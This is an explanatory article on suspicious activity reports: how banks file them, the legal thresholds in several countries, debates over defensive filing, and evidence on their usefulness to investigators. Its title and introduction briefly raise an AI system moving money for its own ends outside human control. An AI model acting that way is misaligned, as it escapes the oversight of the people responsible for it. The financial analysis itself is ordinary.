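# Suspicious activity reports: how many are filed, how few lead to enforcement, and whether they would expose an AI-controlled actor

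## How a suspicious activity report is made and who reads it

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a bank or other firm tells the authorities that it suspects a customer or transaction is linked to crime. Many countries call it a suspicious transaction report. The firm sends it to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), the public body that analyses such reports and passes them on. In the United States, the FIU is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. In Britain, it is the UKFIU, part of the National Crime Agency.

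Suspicious activity reports are meant to alert police to payments that banks see but have no power to investigate. Police have that power, but they normally need a reason before they can look into an account. American firms filed 4.8 million reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The authorities can tie only a small share of such reports to an investigation, a seizure or a conviction. Some people conclude that needless reports make the useful ones harder to find. Others argue that most of the reports' benefits do not appear in court statistics, and a third group argues that the law makes banks report the wrong things. A newer question is whether the reports would also expose money that an AI system moves for its own ends, outside human control. All of these arguments depend on how a report is made and who,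 if anyone, reads it.

### One case, from payment to file

Joan Pike, an invented customer, works in a school kitchen in Ohio and has used the same bank for eleven years. She uses her account to receive her wages and pay her rent, and the balance rarely passes $3,000. Then, over four days in March, nine people who have never paid her before send her a total of $8,300, and she forwards nearly all of each payment to a cryptocurrency exchange within hours.

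The bank's monitoring software checks every account against a set of rules, one of which flags money that arrives from new senders and leaves almost at once. An alert only means that a person should review the activity. Someone who sells a car in instalments or collects money for a colleague's funeral can trigger the same rule.

An analyst opens the alert and compares the payments with what the bank already knows about Pike. The payment references are blank and the senders live in six states, so the analyst escalates the alert. If the senders had written "sofa" and "dining table" in the references, the analyst would have noted the explanation and closed the alert, as happens with most alerts.

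The bank's investigator has more time and can ask more questions, including of Pike. Pike explains that a man she met online wanted help passing on payments for his business. That makes her a money mule (someone who moves criminal money for somebody else, knowingly or not) and quite possibly also a victim. The investigator can also ask the banks that sent the money, because section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered institutions share information about suspected laundering. FinCEN counted about 65,480 SARs in fiscal 2025 that referred to such sharing, or roughly 1.4 percent, which suggests that most reports rest on information from only one bank.

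If the bank decides to report, the investigator fills in a form with names, account numbers, dates and amounts, and adds a written explanation of why the activity looks suspicious. A report usually has to match a search before a person reads it, so it matters where each detail goes on the form. In its *UKFIU SARs Best Practice Guidance* (2025), the National Crime Agency warns British firms that a report may not appear in relevant searches if they put details only in the free-text explanation and leave the proper fields empty. The agency also asks for the reference numbers of earlier reports on the same person, since officers may miss the connection without them.

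Pike's report is now in FinCEN's database, and what happens to it next depends mostly on other people's cases. Suppose that fourteen months later a detective in Arizona, helping a widower who lost his savings to an online romance scam, searches for the name on one of his transfers and finds the report on Pike. The detective asks Pike's bank for the supporting documents, and the wallet address at the exchange leads away from Ohio and towards the people who recruited her. If the widower is instead too embarrassed to go to the police, nobody searches for the name and the report goes unused, even though it is just as accurate and well written.

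### What counts as suspicion

American banks work from a rule under the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law (since amended several times) on which US reporting duties rest. The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to a completed or attempted transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of the following:

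- the money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction serves to disguise such money;
- the customer designed the transaction to evade the Act's own requirements, for example by splitting up cash deposits;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

Under the last branch, a bank doesn't need to identify a crime, only an odd transaction with no good explanation. Pike's payments met that description before she mentioned the man online. Because the rule also applies when a bank "has reason to suspect", the bank can't use the defence that nobody there was suspicious.

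FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, in the US bank examiners' manual, lists other reporting thresholds for banks: any amount for crimes by the bank's own insiders, $5,000 for other crimes where the bank can identify a suspect, and $25,000 where it cannot. Money services businesses, such as firms that transmit money, must report suspicious activity from $2,000 under a parallel section of the Code of Federal Regulations. Any of these firms may also voluntarily report activity below its threshold.

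In Britain, the duty to report depends on suspicion of a person rather than of a transaction. Under Section 330 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, someone working in the regulated sector commits an offence if they know or suspect, or have good reason to suspect, that a person is laundering money and fail to report it as soon as practicable. The duty applies only if they can identify that person or the whereabouts of the laundered property, or have information that may help to do so. The section sets no minimum sum, so the duty could arise even if Pike banked in Leeds and had forwarded only £80.

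The Act does not define "suspicion". Firms tend to use the meaning given in *R v Da Silva*, a 2006 Court of Appeal case, which the National Crime Agency quotes: "a possibility, which is more than fanciful, that the relevant facts exist". A vague feeling of unease is not enough. The agency declines to advise firms on exactly where the threshold lies. In the May 2026 issue of its magazine, *SARs in Action*, it tells banks that a police request or court order about a customer may prompt a review but should not be the sole basis for a report.

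Parliament has exempted some cases from the duty to report. Since February 2026, a person does not commit the Section 330 offence if the only grounds for suspicion come from complying with an "eligibility verification notice", a demand for account information under social security law. An older exception covers immigration checks. Without these exceptions, checks that the state orders for other purposes could trigger the duty to report.

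In the European Union, the Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive of 2015 currently requires firms to report when they know, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect that funds of any amount are the proceeds of criminal activity or are linked to terrorist financing. Each member state has written this into its own law, with local variations. From July 2027, firms' duties will instead come from a regulation adopted in 2024, which applies directly in every member state.

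All three legal systems deliberately set a low threshold for reporting. A possibility that is "more than fanciful" is far less than a prosecutor needs to bring a charge. So a bank that reports someone who turns out to be innocent has not necessarily made a mistake, because the law often required the report. Any judgement about the small share of reports that end in court has to take this into account.

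### Who must report, and the price of silence

Banks file most suspicious activity reports, but many other businesses also have a duty to report. About 335,000 registered institutions and other filers send FinCEN reports of one kind or another under the Bank Secrecy Act. In Britain the regulated sector includes solicitors, accountants and estate agents as well as financial firms, and private individuals may also report. The professions file few of the British reports. The banking sector filed 725,382 through the UKFIU's new online portal in the year to March 2025, or 83.7 percent of the national total given in the annexes to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*.

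In Britain, individuals as well as firms can be punished for failing to report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. An employee meets the duty to report by telling the nominated officer, the person the firm appoints to receive internal reports. After that, most of the legal risk falls on the officer, for whom Section 331, *Failure to disclose*, creates a separate offence.

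In the United States, the visible punishment is mostly fines. FinCEN issued civil penalties of more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against TD Bank, the cash carrier Brink's and a Californian card club. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Act, a record for a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The EU directive lets member states set their own penalties, but for serious, repeated or systematic breaches by a bank, the maximum fine in national law must be at least €5 million or 10 percent of annual turnover.

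The Code of Federal Regulations protects an American bank and its staff from liability to anyone for making a report, or for not telling the customer about it. A compliance officer who is unsure whether to report Joan Pike therefore has legal immunity if they report her, but may face a penalty if they don't.

American law also bars the bank from disclosing a report or any information that would reveal that one exists. Banks long found this hard to apply when a customer asked about a blocked payment, and regulators tried to help in September 2026 with FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). The ban does not cover the underlying facts, so Pike's bank may ask her where the money came from, warn her about mule schemes, and tell her that it is closing her account over suspected fraud, but it may not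 tell her that it has filed a report. The regulators accept that a sensible customer might infer that it has.

Britain calls the offence "tipping off", and a related offence covers prejudicing an investigation. A firm may still question a customer while deciding whether to file a report, but the National Crime Agency does not supply or approve wording for awkward conversations. The EU directive contains a similar ban. As a result, the customer, who is best placed to clear up a misunderstanding in the report, never sees it. The UKFIU does not give firms feedback on individual reports.

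### Who reads the reports

In the United States, suspicious activity reports go into a shared database that many agencies can search. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies had access through a tool called BSA Search, and their staff ran about 2.52 million searches. Some federal agencies also connect their own systems to the data, and these systems accounted for another 61.38 million searches. FinCEN's own analysts produced roughly 540 analytical reports for police and other users that year, so the work of finding useful information falls mainly to the agencies. FinCEN's search counts do not measure how often people read reports, because a search may compare a list of names with millions of records. The counts also do not show how many searches returned anything.

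Investigators can search the database for a suspect they already have or use it to find one. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, do the first far more often, and in that sense Pike's Arizona detective is a typical reader. By the IRS's count, they checked the data in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal 2025, while 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened began with a filing.

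American agencies can also seek information about a suspect without waiting for a bank to become suspicious. Under section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act, they can have FinCEN send the suspect's name to financial institutions and ask for matching accounts or transactions. FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025, covering 6,883 subjects, and institutions returned 64,259 positive responses.

Britain also keeps a central database, but the UKFIU sees the reports first. It runs daily searches to pick out reports that a particular agency should see quickly, and others that are too sensitive for general view. After seven to ten days, most of the rest become visible, but only to officers with specific training and accreditation, and they stay searchable for six years. The National Crime Agency says it cannot assure a firm that anyone in law enforcement will review a given report. According to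 the agency, a little over 1,600 people were using the new search system by May 2026, while the older tools were still running.

The second British element is the consent request, officially a request for a defence against money laundering (DAML). A bank may itself commit a laundering offence if it moves property it knows or suspects to be criminal, and closing a suspect's account and handing over the balance can count as moving it. So the bank describes the transaction it wants to carry out, asks the UKFIU for a defence in advance, and waits until it gets an answer or a short notice period runs out. Because the bank is waiting, somebody has a reason to read these reports right away, which is not the case for an ordinary American SAR.

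A case in *SARs in Action* shows how a report can start an investigation as well as add to an existing one. Monitoring software flagged an account for suspicious payment connections, and the bank suspected that the customer was working in Britain without permission. It asked for proof of the right to work and received a passport whose entry stamp had expired. The bank decided to end the relationship and requested a defence so that it could release the remaining balance of just over £10,000. The UKFIU passed the request to a law enforcement agency that had not previously known of the customer. The agency obtained a freezing order and eventually secured the forfeiture of more than £20,000 across several accounts. The National Crime Agency chose this example for its own magazine, so it does not show how often reports lead to such results.

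In many EU countries, the FIU analyses the reports before police get access to them. The directive makes each FIU responsible for analysing what it receives and for passing on the results when it finds grounds to suspect laundering or a related crime. A detective there typically cannot browse the raw reports, and gets only what the FIU selects or releases on request. This protects bank customers whom nobody has good reason to investigate, and spares the police many irrelevant reports, but it also makes the FIU a bottleneck. If its analysts find no grounds for suspicion in the report on Pike, the report goes no further unless a later request or match brings it back up.

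The Netherlands goes further and splits the judgement between firms and its financial intelligence unit, FIU-Nederland. Firms report "unusual" transactions, a deliberately wider category. Some qualify under objective indicators, such as a cash payment above a fixed amount, and others because the firm sees a possible link to laundering or terrorist financing. FIU-Nederland then examines them using police and other records and formally declares some of them "suspicious". Only these go to the investigative services. Pike's bank in Ohio suspected her itself, but a bank in Utrecht would have reported her payments as unusual and left a public official to decide whether they were suspicious.

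The vocabulary can therefore mislead anyone comparing national figures. A Dutch total of suspicious transactions counts cases a state body has already selected, whereas an American total of suspicious activity reports counts everything firms chose to send. The Netherlands would almost certainly show a higher rate of investigation per "suspicious" case, whatever the quality of the banks' work. Standards may converge somewhat, as a headline on AMLP Forum's trade-news page *NCA issues latest edition of the SARs Reporter Booklet* mentions a consultation by the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority on common standards for reporting suspicions.

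### Cash reports are something else

In American statistics, suspicious activity reports can also be confused with currency transaction reports (CTRs). A financial institution must file a CTR when one person deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it suspects anything. A restaurant owner who deposits more than that after a good weekend triggers a CTR, and so does a drug dealer who deposits the same amount.

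FinCEN received 21.5 million of these filings in fiscal 2025 and 4.8 million SARs, so SARs made up only about 18 percent of the two together. Both count as "BSA reports" or "BSA filings", as do declarations of foreign bank accounts and of cash carried across the border. The search totals above cover all of these. The tax investigators' figure of 11.7 percent does too, but FinCEN gives a breakdown for it, and about nine in ten of those investigations began with SARs. Britain has no equivalent routine report on large cash transactions, which is one more reason not to compare its totals with a combined American one.

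A customer who learns about the $10,000 threshold for cash reports may start depositing $9,500 at a time. Evading the cash report is itself a ground for a SAR, so the bank must file one if it has reason to suspect that motive. FinCEN can also change the threshold. In September 2026 it renewed an order that requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to file cash reports from $1,000 upwards until March 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Such an order can raise the number of filings without any increase in suspicion.

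## The case that defensive filing buries the useful reports

Joan Pike's bank has immunity if it reports her and may be penalized if it does not. Critics of the present system argue that this imbalance encourages defensive filing, in which a firm reports a customer mainly to protect itself and not because anyone there thinks the report is useful. William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, said such reports covered activity that "really is not suspicious" and added, "We all know this phenomenon is occurring".

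Critics worry about wasted effort, but their main concern is that if banks file enough needless reports, investigators can no longer tell which ones deserve attention and may catch fewer criminals than before. On this view, raising fines on banks to fight money laundering could end up helping the launderers.

### How a higher fine can destroy information

The economist Előd Takáts first modeled this worry mathematically in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). The name comes from the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that people stopped listening. He published later versions as an IMF working paper in 2007 and a journal article in 2011.

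The model has two players, a bank and a public authority. The bank handles a transfer that might be laundering. It can pay to check the transfer, which produces either a strong or a weak sign of crime. The sign is right more often than not but never certain. The bank can then pay again to file a report. The authority cannot see the sign, only whether the bank filed, and decides on that basis how hard to investigate. It fines the bank when it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for a false alarm. Nobody can reconstruct afterwards how suspicious the transfer looked.

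An invented example shows why it matters which transfers a bank reports. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, far more than in real life, and that the bank's check is right nine times out of ten. The bank then flags 90 of the criminal transfers and, wrongly, 90 of the 900 honest ones. If it reports only these 180, the authority knows that half of them are criminal, compared with 10 of the other 820. If it reports all 1,000, the authority knows only that one transfer in ten is criminal, which it would have known without any reports.

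In Takáts's model, the authority puts more effort into investigating a transfer the more likely it is to be criminal. With suitable costs, it would uncover about 45 of the 100 criminal transfers when the bank reports selectively, but only 10 when the bank reports everything. Part of the difference is because good information makes it worth spending more on investigations. But the authority would still uncover about 21 with selective reporting if it kept to the smaller budget it would choose without useful reports.

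The bank's choice depends on the fine. If the fine is very low, the bank would rather risk paying it than pay for checks, so it neither checks nor reports. A moderate fine makes it worthwhile to check transfers and report those with strong signs of crime. Once the fine is high enough, the bank reports every transfer, including those with weak signs, because even those carry a small chance of crime. Prosecutions then fall back to the level they would have reached with no reports at all. Takáts called this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as tax rates go up. When fines are that high, society is worse off than with no fines, because it also pays for the checks and the paperwork.

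### When it pays a bank to file

A simpler calculation, which ignores how the authority responds, shows how a fine affects a single filing decision. Let *p* be the chance that a customer is laundering money, *q* the chance that the authorities discover the crime if the bank misses it, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report. Not filing costs the bank *p* × *q* × *F* on average, while filing costs *c*. The bank therefore saves money by filing whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(*qF*).

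Suppose a report costs a bank $500, and the authorities discover half of the crimes it misses and fine it $1 million for each. The bank should then report any customer with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being a launderer. Of every 1,000 customers with exactly that chance, 999 are innocent.

| Situation | Cost of a report | Chance of discovery | Fine | Cutoff for filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
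| Starting point | $500 | 50% | $1 million | 0.1% |
| The fine doubles | $500 | 50% | $2 million | 0.05% |
| Reports become half as expensive | $250 | 50% | $1 million | 0.05% |
| The government adds a $500 fee per report | $1,000 | 50% | $1 million | 0.2% |

If the people who paid Pike had written "sofa" and "dining table" in the payment references, the analyst might still see one chance in 500 that the furniture was a cover story. On the starting numbers, the bank would do better to report her anyway. A lawyer could well call such a small chance "fanciful", in which case British law would not require a report. A report becomes financially prudent at a much smaller chance of crime than the one that makes it legally necessary, and defensive filing happens when the chance falls between the two.

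In the full model, the authority chooses how hard to look for missed crimes, so *q* is not fixed, and the bank has only two grades of suspicion, so its reporting jumps instead of rising gradually. In the example with 1,000 transfers, if a check costs $5 and a report $500, selective reporting works only when the fine is between about $87,000 and $3.4 million. Below that range the bank has too little reason to keep checking, and above it the bank reports everyone.

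### Lower fines and a fee for each report

Takáts proposed lower fines, although a long tradition in economics recommends harsh ones. Harsh fines may deter criminals, but the bank in the model is an honest informant, and they distort the information it provides. The model even implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The authority investigates more in that case, so a missed crime is more likely to come to light and the same fine weighs more heavily on the bank. Takáts concluded that Congress may have made a natural mistake when it raised fines through the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001.

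A fee for each report would directly discourage weak reports. Banks currently face no penalty for false alarms, one of which, according to Takáts, was about Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader. Every extra report makes the others a little less informative, and a fee would charge the bank for some of that harm. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, and each bank would still save money by filing fewer reports. Takáts also suggested that supervisors could promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines.

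A fee would also stop banks from filing some reports that could have helped an investigation. In the table above, the $500 fee removes reports on customers whose chance of being criminals is between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. Investigators would lose at most one real launderer for every 500 reports the fee prevented. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm the 499 needless reports do and whether banks really file at such low levels of suspicion.

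### Did reports get worse when penalties rose?

Takáts compared the model with American figures from 1996 to 2004. Total fines and restitution for money laundering rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's penalties for neglecting reporting duties rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 each year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 each year between 2001 and 2004. Yet federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined.

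The figures fit the model, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that prosecutors moved to terrorism cases after September 2001. Because the figures cover the whole country, they can't be used to compare banks that faced higher fines with similar banks that didn't. Takáts called the evidence "scattered" and presented the remedies as suggestions for debate.

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) had better data in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*. They worked at Italy's central bank and its FIU, and could see how many reports each bank filed and how the FIU rated each report's risk, from 0 to 5. Their sample covered 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of these banks and followed up in 192 cases with disciplinary action, from a reprimand letter to a request for a fine. The researchers compared the inspected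 banks, before and after the visit, with similar banks that were not inspected.

After an inspection, banks filed about 18 percent more reports. Each quarter, the average bank filed about 1.6 more reports that the FIU rated low-risk and 1.7 more that it rated high-risk, and the share of high-risk reports did not change measurably. If banks had just become more nervous, most of the extra reports should have been poor ones. The increase came mainly from banks that had faced disciplinary action, so the threat of punishment still seems to have mattered.

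The banks may also have tried to make their reports look more important. The number of reports they rated high-risk rose by 17 percent and the number they rated low-risk by only 7 percent, but the FIU's ratings did not show the same shift. The evidence is also limited because supervisors did not choose banks for inspection at random, the FIU's ratings measure apparent risk and not whether a crime took place, and the researchers were assessing their own employers. Still, this is the most direct of these tests, and it is evidence against the claim that pressure on banks produces only useless reports.

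By contrast, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concludes that Italian banks began to report on weaker evidence when Italy stopped relying on fixed criteria for suspicious transactions in 2009 and asked them to judge the risk themselves. The FIU dismissed 7.5 percent of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7 percent in 2009.

By 2011, however, the dismissal rate had fallen to 4 percent. The FIU had a backlog in the early years and then introduced a new computer system, so its dismissals depended partly on its own working methods. The researchers also could not observe how much evidence banks required. They estimated it from the number of reports relative to the number of crimes, so any increase in reports looks like a lower standard. In their regressions, one of the two correlations their conclusion needed had the wrong sign. The study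 offers only weak support for the crying-wolf view.

Gara and colleagues also describe a 2009 comparison by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden of similar reforms in the Netherlands and the United States. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks, but only more numerous in the United States, where supervisors preferred harsh sanctions. Takáts would predict this, although the two countries differ in many other ways, including the Dutch practice of letting banks report transactions that are merely unusual.

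The Italian inspections and the American experience need not contradict each other. In Takáts's model, pressure improves reporting until the fine becomes excessive. Half of the Italian banks operated in a single province, and the median bank filed two reports a quarter, so many could have been missing activity they should have reported. By contrast, fifteen of America's largest banks file more than 550,000 reports a year, an average of over 36,000 each, according to the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. Evidence that small Italian banks should file more reports is weak evidence about whether the largest American banks should.

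Real fines also differ from the one in the model because, as Takáts acknowledged, regulators formally punish banks for poor detection and reporting procedures, not for each missed launderer. A bank that fears such a fine can file more reports, but it can also buy better monitoring or train its staff, which need not increase the number of reports.

### What an audit of British reports found

Staff at the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, read 563 consent requests for its *Anti-money laundering* (2019). In a consent request, a firm seeks a defence before it moves suspect money. The 563 were all the requests that the UKFIU received on five separate weekdays. The staff also read 100 ordinary reports, which the UKFIU selected at random.

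The staff checked whether each report described a possibility of crime that was "more than fanciful", as the courts require. Of the consent requests, 81 (about one in seven) did not meet this standard, and neither did 13 of the ordinary reports. The sample of ordinary reports was small, so the true share among them could plausibly be from 7 to 21 percent.

Some of the failures were striking:

- A high street bank asked for consent to a payment of under £100 to an ordinary shop in Amsterdam, because the customer might buy something lawful that a drug user could use.
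- One investigator at a large bank reviewed an automated alert and closed it. A second investigator then reported the customer without giving any reason beyond the original alert.
- A British professional from an ethnic minority was buying a property with money from their parents' country of origin, and had documents to show where it came from. The firm reported the purchase because it had never handled a transaction from that country.

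Other requests passed the legal test but added little. The Commission counted 128 that repeated what a firm had already told the UKFIU or another agency, such as the fraud-reporting service. It also counted 49 that contained only public information and 37 that a law enforcement agency had prompted. These categories may overlap, so adding them together would not give the total share of useless requests.

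The audit supports a moderate version of the critics' case. About six in seven reports met the legal standard, so most were not needless under the law. The Commission's staff did not ask police officers which reports were helpful. They judged only what was on the form, so a report would have failed if the bank had good reasons for suspicion but forgot to write them down.

The Commission blamed bad reports on confusion about the law as well as on fear of prosecution or criticism from a regulator, so not every bad report is defensive. Its main remedies were official guidance on suspicion and a standard form, and it wanted more research before anyone raised the threshold for reporting. Dickson Minto, a law firm, told the Commission that almost all of its mandatory reports were of no general use to the National Crime Agency, but that the law was so broad that the firm had no choice. Lower fines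 would leave that legal duty in place and might lead such a firm to breach it more often.

Some firms appear to file reports without much thought. The Commission cites a 2018 evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, in which British firms said they sometimes reported unexplained transactions without investigating further. But the evaluators also criticised many sectors for filing too few reports. A general cut in fines would ease the pressure on businesses that barely report as well as on cautious banks.

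### What a report costs

The less time a report takes, the easier it is for a bank to file defensively, but estimates of that time differ greatly. FinCEN put the average at 1.98 hours and a Bank Policy Institute survey put it at 21.41, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The survey covered the fifteen large banks mentioned above, all with at least $100 billion in assets. The institute, which also produced the often-quoted finding that police followed up only about 4 percent of reports, campaigns for lighter rules and so has an interest in a high estimate.

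If each report takes 21.41 hours, the fifteen banks would spend nearly 12 million hours a year on their reports, the work of almost 6,000 full-time employees. FinCEN's estimate implies that about 550 people could do it. Much of the difference probably comes from what each estimate counts, since filling in a form may take two hours, while the investigation before it can take days.

When a bank decides whether to file a report, only the cost it can still avoid matters. If an investigator has already spent nineteen hours on an account, closing the case won't recover them. If the form takes two more hours at an assumed $60 an hour, filing costs another $120, and the cutoff in the earlier example drops from 0.1 to about 0.02 percent. If the bank could save all 21 hours by ignoring the alert, the cutoff would be about 0.25 percent. So the bank may be fairly selective about which alerts it investigates,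 and then report almost anything it has investigated at length.

Technology can further lower the cutoff for filing. Takáts warned that cheaper reporting would encourage crying wolf, just as higher fines do, and suggested raising the fee to compensate. Electronic filing and automatic drafting save banks money on each report, which also makes it easier to file reports just in case.

### Other reasons for the growth

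By Takáts's figures, American firms filed fewer than 700,000 suspicious activity reports in 2004. They filed 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. The British total rose from 463,938 in the year to March 2018 to roughly 867,000 seven years later. Fear of fines is one possible cause of this growth, but several others would produce the same increase.

The number of firms with a duty to report has grown. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* found that American filings after the PATRIOT Act were 55 percent above their earlier trend. But around that time the government also extended the duty to businesses such as casinos and money transmitters. Takáts's figures give a rough idea of how much these businesses added. Between 2001 and 2004, total reports grew by about 121,000 a year, and banks and similar institutions accounted for only 45,000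 of that. More than 60 percent of the growth therefore came from other kinds of firms, many of which had only just begun to report.

People also make more payments than they used to, which means more suspicious ones even if banks' standards stay the same. But growth in payments cannot explain the whole increase in reports everywhere. In Italy, reports rose by more than a third relative to the volume of bank transactions between 2009 and 2012, according to figures from dalla Pellegrina and colleagues.

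Repeat reports also inflate the totals. A bank may report the same customer several times if the suspicious activity continues, and two banks may report the two ends of the same transfer. In the Law Commission's sample, 56 consent requests concerned transactions related to ones the same firm had reported separately. The number of reports can therefore double without banks suspecting twice as many people.

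Filings may also have risen because there is more crime or because banks detect more of it. Thomson Reuters' *Suspicious Activity Reports 2023* (2023) lists better detection, the spread of mobile banking and government pandemic aid programmes among the possible causes of the recent rise. It also describes defensive filing as widely recognised. Thomson Reuters sells compliance products, and the report does not show how much each cause contributed.

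*Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) offers the rival explanation that is most awkward for the critics. It found more reports in American counties where banks face stronger competition, earn lower profits or have too little capital. In its account, banks under pressure to make money adopt lax reporting policies, which attract criminal customers, and the extra crime leads to more reports. If this is right, a high number of reports can mean that banks fear punishment too little, and lowering fines would attract more criminals and increase the number of reports.

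All of these causes could operate at once, and total filings don't show how much each contributes. A better test is whether the additional reports are worse than the earlier ones, so the Italian inspections deserve more weight than rising volume.

### When needless reports get in the way

Takáts's result also depends on the assumption that the authority learns only that the bank filed a report. A real report contains names, account numbers and an explanation, so an investigator can in principle set the weak ones aside. In practice, the explanation may not help much. The Law Commission found objective grounds for suspicion in only 32 of its 100 ordinary reports. An investigator would have had little basis for ranking the other 68 by seriousness, rather like the authority in the model.

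Because the database is searchable, the detective in Arizona who looks up a name from the widower's bank transfers does not have to read the other 4.8 million reports from that year. Needless reports about strangers barely slow the detective unless they happen to match the search. They do more harm when an analyst has no name to look for and is trying to find unknown criminals among all the reports, because a lower share of real criminals means more false leads for each one found.

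The damage is clearest when officials have to read every report. British consent requests have a legal deadline, and the UKFIU received about 4,000 in February 2019, twice as many as a year earlier. The National Crime Agency told the Law Commission that this was "clearly" unsustainable. In the year to March 2018, the UKFIU closed 2,015 requests, about 9 percent of the total, because firms had withdrawn them, made them by mistake or left out essential information. Officials could have spent the time those requests took on urgent ones.

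The customer suffers too, because the bank holds up the money while it waits for an answer. David Lonsdale, a barrister, told the Commission that his bank froze his personal and business accounts at Christmas and would not explain why. He had £20 in cash, a mortgage payment due and employees to pay. He obtained an urgent court order to get his money back, and the bank then told him it was closing his accounts.

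## The case that reports are worth more than prosecutions show

FinCEN and many police agencies think it is wrong to judge reports by how many prosecutions they lead to. By that measure, the report naming Joan Pike is a failure if no detective ever searches for her name. A bank files a report once, but investigators can search it for years, and nobody knows on the day of filing which names will matter later. Similarly, most entries in a land registry never feature in a lawsuit, but a lawyer who needs to know who owns a house can find out in minutes.

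The defenders also argue that police would have to work more slowly without the reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the usual alternative in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). An investigator who knows a suspect's name, but not where the suspect banks, may need surveillance or informants to find the bank, and then a prosecutor's help to subpoena its records. Those records may point to a second bank, which requires another subpoena. An official at one agency told GAO that this process can take weeks to months. A SAR names the bank immediately, and the bank must provide the supporting documents on request, without a subpoena, so a report can save months of work without adding to the number of convictions.

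### What investigators do with the reports

Kenneth Blanco, then FinCEN's director, listed the main uses at an awards ceremony covered by ABA Banking Journal (2019): the reports provide leads, help expand cases, identify criminal networks and alert the authorities to trends. Police agencies say the reports also help to trace assets.

Federal, state and local officers meet in "SAR review teams" to open new cases. The teams cover all 94 federal judicial districts. They read recent reports from their area and assign the promising ones to an agency. A team in Ohio could pick out Pike's report even if no victim had complained, for instance because four other local customers had sent money to the same cryptocurrency wallet. According to IRS (2026), these teams seized assets worth $385.4 million in the three fiscal years to 2025.

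A report can add accounts, addresses and associates to a case that is already open. The FBI runs a monthly search for filings that match its open cases and emails the results to the agents in charge. A report can also show that a suspect is probably innocent or that part of an inquiry isn't worth pursuing. That saves work, but a count of prosecutions doesn't measure that benefit.

Investigators trace assets so a court can order criminals to give them up or repay their victims. In a New Hampshire case against a man who exchanged fraud victims' cash for bitcoin, more than 600 reports helped identify over 50 victims, several bank accounts and millions of dollars in assets. The man forfeited $5.2 million, according to FinCEN's *Compilation of Award Recipient & Nominated Cases*.

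Each bank sees mainly its own customers' side of a financial network, so trends only appear when someone reads many reports together. Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* reports that FinCEN pooled SARs filed between February 2024 and July 2025 and found about $9 billion in potential shadow-banking flows tied to Iranian networks. This kind of analysis may help banks recognise the pattern next time, even if prosecutors never charge anyone named in the reports.

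### What federal investigators told GAO

Much of the evidence for these uses comes from agencies that want to keep receiving the reports. GAO, which is more independent, surveyed a random sample of 5,257 of the roughly 42,300 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. It asked them between November 2019 and March 2020 about their work from 2015 through 2018. About 57 percent replied, and GAO weighted the answers to correct for different response rates across agencies, types of work and seniority levels.

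GAO estimated that 72 percent of those who worked on investigations had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in that work. The share was 95 percent among the tax authority's criminal investigators and 63 percent at the Secret Service. Of those who worked on fraud, 89 percent had used the reports for it, compared with 74 percent for drug trafficking and 27 percent for human trafficking. Until 2018 the SAR form had no separate category for human trafficking, so investigators had to guess which words a bank might have used.

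Some of the headline results sound stronger than they are. Among people who used the reports to start investigations, 93 percent said they found relevant ones for identifying new suspects or networks "almost always, frequently, or occasionally", but 26 percent chose "almost always", 34 percent "frequently" and a third "occasionally". Forty-six percent told GAO that they "almost always" or "frequently" found reports that gave them at least part of the basis for opening a case.

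The most useful question was whether investigators could have found the same information elsewhere. Of those who used reports to start cases, 47 percent said they could not. Another 33 percent had an alternative that took more steps, 7 percent had one that was just as efficient, and 13 percent did not know. So about four in ten could probably have pursued their cases without the reports, which mainly saved them time.

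Respondents were giving opinions about work up to five years old, and they receive the information free while banks pay to produce it. That probably makes their answers too favourable. But some may have underestimated the reports' value. The FBI analyses filings centrally, so an agent may not know that a lead came from one. A prosecutor may receive a suspect's bank records without the confidential report that led an investigator to them. The survey also covered cash reports, so its results don't show the value of SARs alone.

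### What each agency counts as use

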